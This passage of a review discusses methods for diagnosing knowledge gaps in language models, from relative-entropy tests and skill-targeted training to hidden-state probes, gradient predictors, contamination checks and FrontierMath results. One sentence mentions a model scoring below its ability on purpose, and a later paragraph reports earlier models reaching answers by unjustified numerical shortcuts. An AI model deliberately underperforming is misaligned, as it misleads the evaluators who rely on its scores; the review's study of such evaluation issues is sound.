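*Diagnosing and Remedying Knowledge Deficiencies in LLMs via Label-free Curricular Meaningful Learning* (Xiong, Ying and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier method that needs no correct answers. It gives the model a multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once with a relevant fact, such as "Trees remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere". If the fact changes the model's probabilities for the options a lot, the method classifies the model as lacking the fact or unable to use it.

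The size of the change is the relative entropy:

RE = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the probability of option i before the model sees the fact, and Qᵢ is its probability afterwards. Suppose a model gives two options a probability of 0.5 each. If the fact changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, then RE = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51, using natural logarithms. A change to 0.6 and 0.4 gives only 0.02, which is below the 0.1 at which the mildest category of gap starts.

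The formula gives 0.51 whether the fact moves the model towards the right option or away from it. Xiong and colleagues count both as gaps because, they argue, a model that understood the fact would not be misled by it. But a fact that has little to do with the question could mislead even a model that understands the fact. The method also misses cases where the model is confident in a wrong answer and the fact hardly changes its probabilities.

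ChatGPT wrote one training example for each mild gap and up to four for each severe one, and the models trained on them in order from mild to severe. Control models received the same number of examples, but about randomly chosen facts. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks and separate scores on one of them, the mathematics benchmark GSM-Plus.

| | Average: before | Random facts | Flagged facts | Maths: before | Random facts | Flagged facts |
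|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.6 | 52.5 | 56.1 | 29.9 | 31.2 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 61.9 | 64.7 | 61.9 | 61.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 63.3 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 33.1 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 6.7 |

Training on flagged facts gave all four models a higher average than training on random facts, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. But in mathematics, all four got slightly worse after training on flagged facts, and three did worse than after training on random facts.

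Some of the averages depend heavily on one small benchmark. Llama 3 gained 1.9 points on average, and 1.7 of those came from CRASS, a set of questions about what would have happened if something had been different. All the CRASS scores are multiples of one sixtieth, so the benchmark may have only 60 questions. If so, Llama 3 got seven more right.

The random-facts control also differed in more than the choice of facts. ChatGPT wrote the targeted examples from both a fact and the question that had exposed the gap, and the models were trained on them in order of severity. The random examples used neither the questions nor the ordering. When the targeted training included only one example per flagged fact, or 40% of the data, three of the four models did worse than the control, so the amount of training data mattered too.

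### Training on missing skills

*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) used stronger controls. In its method, STAT, a larger model teaches a small one. The small model first attempts 1,000 MATH questions, and a separate program scores each step of its solutions to identify about 500 questions that the model struggled with. The teacher, GPT-4o mini, reads the solutions to these questions and names two or three missing skills for each from a list of 128. STAT then either selects existing training questions that need those skills or has the teacher write new ones.

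One problem is to find the value of k in an equation for an ellipse. A small model handled the geometry and reached √(k−1)/√k = 1/√k, which gives k = 2, but it concluded that any value of k would work. STAT gives the model practice in solving equations, whereas choosing similar questions would give it more problems about ellipses.

He et al. compared STAT with several other ways of choosing training data, using 9,500 question-answer pairs for each. The table shows accuracy on MATH questions that they had not used for diagnosis.

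| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| Questions of every kind | 27.8% | 45.2% | 56.6% |
| Hardest questions only | 28.4% | 45.6% | 56.7% |
| Existing questions similar to the failures | 27.4% | 46.0% | 57.5% |
| New questions similar to the failures | 28.4% | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| Existing questions chosen by missing skill | 32.4% | 51.5% | 58.4% |
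| New questions written for missing skills | 34.5% | 50.2% | 59.4% |

The most informative comparison is between existing questions chosen by missing skill and those chosen by similarity. Choosing by missing skill was better by 5.0, 5.5 and 0.9 points. Cleaner data can't explain the difference, because both sets have about 4,000 distinct questions from the same collection, with the same kind of solutions. Difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, because training on only the hardest questions helped little.

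The models also improved on most of the other mathematics tests, with no clear losses. He and colleagues did not test other subjects, so the models may have got worse at writing or programming. The averages over all the tests make the gains look broader than they were. With new questions, Llama 3.2 3B gained 6.7 points on average. A third of that gain came from two 30-question competition papers, on which it solved six more questions at least once in 64 attempts.

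He and colleagues trained the models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and learns from its more successful attempts. This removed most of the advantage Qwen had gained from training on new questions for its missing skills. It scored 61.8% on MATH with both kinds of training and 61.6% with reinforcement learning alone. Llama 3.2 3B kept an advantage of more than five points.

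The diagnoses were not very consistent between models. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet also named the missing skills, it agreed with only 43% of those GPT-4o mini had named. Training on a partly wrong diagnosis can still work if the practice covers useful skills.

### What the gains leave open

All three of He and colleagues' models lacked mostly the same skills, with algebra and equation solving near the top of the list. Almost every branch of mathematics uses these skills, so extra practice in them might help any small model. If so, the gains would not show that the teacher had diagnosed each model correctly. He and colleagues did not train any model on data chosen for another, or on skills it already had, which could have tested this.

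Targeted data can also be closer to the test. In both STAT and EvalTree, the diagnostic questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions. A diagnosis can therefore reflect which skills are most common in the benchmark, and training on a common skill raises the total score more than training on a rare one, even if the model is equally weak in both. In STAT, the similarity-based controls had the same information, but the other controls did not.

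Researchers could rule out many of these explanations by exchanging training data between models. Suppose one model is weak in geometry and another in probability. The researchers train one copy of each model on geometry questions and another copy on the same number of probability questions. The next table shows invented gains, in percentage points, on a test with equal numbers of geometry and probability questions.

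| | Geometry-weak model | Probability-weak model |
|---|---|---|
| **If the diagnoses are right** | | |
| Geometry set | +6 | +2 |
| Probability set | +2 | +6 |
| **If the geometry set is just better** | | |
| Geometry set | +6 | +6 |
| Probability set | +2 | +2 |

An experiment with only the geometry-weak model would give +6 and +2 in both cases. It would seem to confirm the diagnosis even if the result came only from the geometry questions being cleaner, more suitable in difficulty or more similar to the test.

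## What a graded answer shows about a model's knowledge

A higher score after extra training doesn't show whether a model learned something new or got better at using what it already knew. A single graded answer leaves the same uncertainty. For example, if a model answers "The Stone Roses" to the question "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", the evaluator records a 0 because the correct answer is Oasis. The evaluator could draw several conclusions about the model from that 0, and each needs different evidence.

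| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model got the question wrong this time | One answer and a correct key |
| It usually gets the question wrong | Many answers to the same prompt |
| It can't answer under any reasonable prompt | Failures despite rewording, added context and time to reason |
| It stores the fact but fails to use it | Success with another prompt, or a trace of the fact in its internal activations |
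| It doesn't store the fact | Failure of every such search, which still isn't proof |

An evaluator who writes that a model "lacks" a piece of knowledge is making the last claim, but usually has evidence only for the first or second. A model may also score below its ability on purpose.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the Oasis question to introduce a method for separating facts that a model lacks from facts that it stores but can't recall. A language model extracted 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. Thirteen models then answered every question eight times, both with and without reasoning first. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

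To test whether a model stores a fact, the researchers gave the model the original passage up to the answer. For the Oasis fact, the passage might end with "Oasis played their first gig at the", and the model would have to name the club. In a second version, a question replaces the last sentence. A model that passes either version without reasoning counts as storing the fact. To count as knowing it, the model has to pass four questions without the passage. Two ask where Oasis first played, in different words, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk.

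GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98% of the facts by this test. Without reasoning, they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and with reasoning they failed on 11 to 12%. By contrast, the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 lacked 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version lacked 23%. A wrong answer about Oasis therefore probably means a missing fact in the smallest Gemma but a failure of recall in Gemini 3 Pro. Training on the fact might help Gemma, while reasoning before answering may be enough for Gemini.

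Rare facts were harder to recall even when a model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Among the stored facts, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

The definitions exaggerate the difference between storing and knowing a fact, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests to store it but all four questions to know it. Suppose a model passes each test or question for 85% of the facts, independently of the others. It would count as storing 98% of the facts (1 − 0.15²) but as knowing only 52% (0.85⁴), even if the passage gave it no help. A model that passes one question about Oasis will usually pass the others, so the actual exaggeration must be smaller. The fairest comparison is between results on the same question with and without the passage,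 because nothing else differs.

The passage may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that nobody could guess from the passage, but a strong model may infer more than they expected. Testing the model on facts from after its training would check for this, because it could complete those correctly only by guessing.

Other results suggest that the label "stored" marks a real difference between facts. Reasoning let the reasoning models produce 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of those they hadn't stored. Most of these questions need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find the fact. Stored facts are probably better known and easier to work out, which could explain part of the difference.

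Nearly all the models did worse on questions that reversed the order of the Wikipedia text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed that order ("Where did Oasis first play?") and 74% when the question reversed it ("Who first played at the Boardwalk?"). When the questions came with answer options, the reverse ones were no harder. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The result is also compatible with the link being stored in only one direction, because a model given "Oasis" as an option can use the forward fact, that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, to recognise the answer.

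Rewording made no significant difference on average in any of 104 comparisons. A model could still get particular facts right in one wording and wrong in the other, as long as the gains and losses balanced. The comparisons tested only wording, so they don't conflict with the effect of answer-option order that Zhang and colleagues found in 2023.

### Right answers that a model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered each question 1,000 times. If the correct answer from the data set never came up, the researchers added it to the candidate answers.

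They then measured how well different scores ranked the candidates:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

If the candidates were Oasis, Blur and The Stone Roses, and a score ranked Oasis above Blur but below The Stone Roses, K would be 1/2. The first kind of score uses the model's probability of giving each answer. For the second, the researchers showed the model an answer and measured its probability of calling the answer true. The third comes from a probe, a simple classifier they trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden states.

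One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 usually answered BMW, which makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate | Probability of giving it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
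| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe ranked both right answers first, although the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. But the probe scored all six answers below 0.5, so an evaluator who used it to judge each answer separately would reject them all and miss the evidence of knowledge, which lies only in the ranking.

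Over all the questions, K averaged 40% higher for the probe than for the best score based on the model's output. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the model never gave a right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

Luck could explain some of these cases. The sampled answers were all wrong on 56% of the questions, and the probe put the added right answer first on about one in six of those (9/56). With only four distinct wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five. With dozens of wrong names, it would rarely do so. The probe might also be responding to the fact that the model didn't produce the added answer. A good control would be to add an equally plausible wrong name that the model never gave and count how often the probe ranks it first.

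The hidden knowledge was hard to use. When the models picked the most probable next word at each step, their answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

A model that fails to answer a question a thousand times with one prompt may still be able to answer it. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question and asked for short answers. Another prompt might have brought out some of the facts that only the probe detected, as Calderon and colleagues suggest.

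### Predicting failure from gradients

A probe can be misled by features of the hidden states that have nothing to do with knowledge, such as the length of the prompt. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, try to avoid this with gradients. A gradient gives the direction and relative size of the small changes to a model's weights that would most quickly alter some measure of its output. GRADE calculates the changes without making them:

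1. Run the question through the model and record the hidden states in each layer.
2. Choose a quantity to reduce. Before the model answers, this is the uncertainty about the next word. Afterwards, it is how improbable the model's own answer was.
3. Calculate the gradient of this quantity in each layer.
4. Estimate how many independent directions the gradient and the hidden states each occupy, and divide the first number by the second.
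5. Train a small neural network to predict from these ratios, one per layer, whether the model can answer the question.

Step 4 uses the stable rank, which counts weak directions less than strong ones. The version used before the model answers divides the sum of the directions' strengths by the largest strength. Strengths of 4, 2 and 2 give (4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2, while strengths of 4, 0 and 0 give 1. If the gradient has a stable rank of 2 and the hidden states have a stable rank of 8, the ratio is 2/8 = 0.25. The ratio depends less on prompt length than the rank of the hidden states does. In one test, their correlations with length were 0.18 and 0.59.

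The next table shows the share of questions for which each method correctly predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B could answer. The comparison method, Align-P, is a classifier that uses hidden states from before the model answers.

| | Align-P | GRADE before the answer | GRADE after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 77.1% | 83.0% | 79.4% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 78.4% | 81.3% | 71.3% |
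| HotpotQA (facts in several steps) | 73.7% | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 75.9% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 69.2% | 71.4% | 83.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75.3% | 77.0% | 89.1% |

GRADE did better on simple facts when applied before the model answered, and better on mathematics when applied afterward, when it could use the written solution. Align-P had the highest accuracy on MMLU, 75.9%, but it could have reached that mainly by giving the more common label. Its AUC was 0.51, so it ranked the questions no better than chance. GRADE's AUC on MMLU was 0.75 before the answer and 0.78 after it.

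These accuracies also exclude borderline questions. For most of the benchmarks, Wang and colleagues counted a question as answerable if at least 80% of the model's sampled answers were right and as unanswerable if at most 20% were. They dropped the questions in between, which made up 8 to 23% of each benchmark.

They also tested GRADE on 500 questions to which a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. It identified 72.6% of them as unanswerable, compared with 67.5% for Align-P. A method that treats consistent answers as correct necessarily identified none. But every question in this set was unanswerable, so a detector that always predicted failure would score 100%. Interpreting the 72.6% also requires knowing how often GRADE predicts failure on questions that a model answers correctly and just as consistently.

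GRADE's "knowledge gap" is a repeated failure to answer, whatever the cause. If a model could complete the sentence about Oasis but always failed to name the band from the club, GRADE's training data would label the question about the club a gap. The gradient also contains no information about the right answer. If the model answers "The Stone Roses", GRADE calculates the changes that would make "The Stone Roses" more probable. The small neural network has to learn from other graded questions which patterns go with mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that the ratio's pattern across layers clearly separated answerable from unanswerable questions, but its size alone didn't. So although the ratio helps to predict errors, it is hard to interpret as a measure of how much knowledge is missing.

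### What a right answer shows

A model that answers "Oasis" may know where the band first played. It may also have guessed. A model that knows only that the Boardwalk was in Manchester might reasonably name the city's most famous band. It may have seen this exact question in a list of trivia. Or it may use a shortcut, such as answering "Oasis" whenever a question mentions a famous band and a British club.

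Changing the question is more informative than repeating it, because a habitual guess gives the same answer every time. If the model also says "Oasis" about a club where a different band started, it is probably guessing or using a shortcut. If it answers the original wording but can't say where Oasis first played, it may have memorised the question. Memorising and knowing are hard to separate for a plain fact, since any knowledge of where Oasis first played comes from memory. The important test is how widely the model can use the fact, just as a correct definition of a rhyme scheme didn't show that GPT-4o could write a rhyme. The distinction is clearer for a mathematics problem, because a model can recall the answer without being able to solve the problem.

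Evaluators test whether a model has memorised questions by writing new ones of the same kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, cites a 2024 study in which scores fell significantly on new questions that resembled those in GSM8K. The reviewers think models had probably seen the original questions in training, a problem known as contamination. But scores can also drop because the new questions are harder. Evaluators could settle this by testing a model trained before the original questions appeared, since it should do equally well on both sets if they are equally difficult.

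More recent evidence comes from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original, very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI funded it and has access to many of the solutions, while Epoch AI holds the rest back. If OpenAI's models had memorised the solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions the company has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports these results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

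| | OpenAI has the solutions | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 |

The differences go in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. The earlier GPT-5 Pro also solved a larger share of the held-back Tier 4 problems, five of 20 compared with three of 28 others, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Memorised solutions therefore don't seem to explain these models' Tier 4 scores, though a modest effect could go undetected with so few problems. The result provides little evidence about public benchmarks such as MMLU.

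Shortcuts are a separate problem, because a model can take one on a question it has never seen. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that when FrontierMath's Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, models had solved only three of its 50 problems, relying on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in the tier. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, commented that models had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, while this solution was close to his own. FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so it would have given both kinds of solution the same mark.

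### Naming the ability

Suppose a benchmark asks where 40 British bands first played, and a model gets 70% right. The benchmark could be called a test of "memory for venues", "knowledge of British music" or "factual knowledge", and each name is a broader claim than the one before. Construct validity concerns whether the benchmark measures what it is named for.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The table shows how many of the articles followed some basic practices.

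| Practice | Share |
|---|---|
| Gives scores for subsets of the items | 80% |
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compares models with people | 32% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |

The 80% comes from the review's coding data, in which 363 of 454 entries recorded subscores. Since only 16% of the articles used statistics to compare results, at least about two thirds must have reported subscores without a measure of uncertainty. Some subscores were for difficulty levels rather than skills, so not all were meant for diagnosis. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52 out of 1) on the 46 articles that two of them read.

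Bean and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's makers precisely define the ability they want to test, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the ability's parts separately. A test of "knowledge of British music" would have to cover more than first concerts. The makers should also check that nothing other than a lack of the ability causes the failures. If the benchmark requires a strict answer format, they can test the format on its own or let the model try again. The items should represent the whole topic, so bands chosen at random from a long list would be better than 40 famous ones. Bean and colleagues give the example of no-calculator exams, which use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on such an exam wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

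They also recommend testing for contamination, reporting uncertainty and analysing errors. With 40 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of about 14 points either way. Error analysis can change how a weakness is described as well as how large it appears. In one evaluation they describe, repeated trials showed that the best results came from responses the models rarely gave, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed. Similarly, "poor knowledge of British music" would be the wrong description of a model that could say where each band first played but couldn't name the band from the venue.

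### When a model makes almost no errors

All these methods require wrong answers, but strong models now give very few on some tests. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026.

| | Version of the test | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
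| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% |

The revised version has 43 problems, two public and 41 private. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the private problems, which corresponds to 40 correct answers and one error. A single error isn't enough to establish a pattern, and it may be a slip.

A model with a nearly perfect score may still have weaknesses, because the test has only a few problems from each branch of mathematics. If five problems concerned topology and a model solved all five, its true success rate on topology problems could still be as low as 55%, since a model with that rate would solve all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

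As a model makes fewer real errors, faults in the test account for a larger share of its recorded errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI had already found issues with two Tier 4 problems in January, one of them a fault in its grading program. A model could therefore have lost marks for correct mathematics on the original version.

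A test can also be too hard for diagnosis. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have memorised a solution. A model has to write a computer-checkable proof or disproof in the programming language Lean, so an unjustified assumption can't earn a mark. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 within the budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. Those four models have identical rows of zeros in the response matrix, so the results can't show how their abilities differ.

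More attempts may change some of the zeros. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, GPT-6 Astra solved three more of the problems. It solved one in two of four attempts and each of the other two in one of three. A model that solves a problem a third of the time will fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time (0.67³), and Epoch AI tried most of the unsolved problems only two to five times.

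A failure may also come from the Lean requirement rather than the mathematics. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the Lean library lacked. To find out why a model failed, an evaluator could also ask for a proof in ordinary language. If mathematicians found that proof correct, the model would have solved the problem and failed only to translate the solution into Lean.
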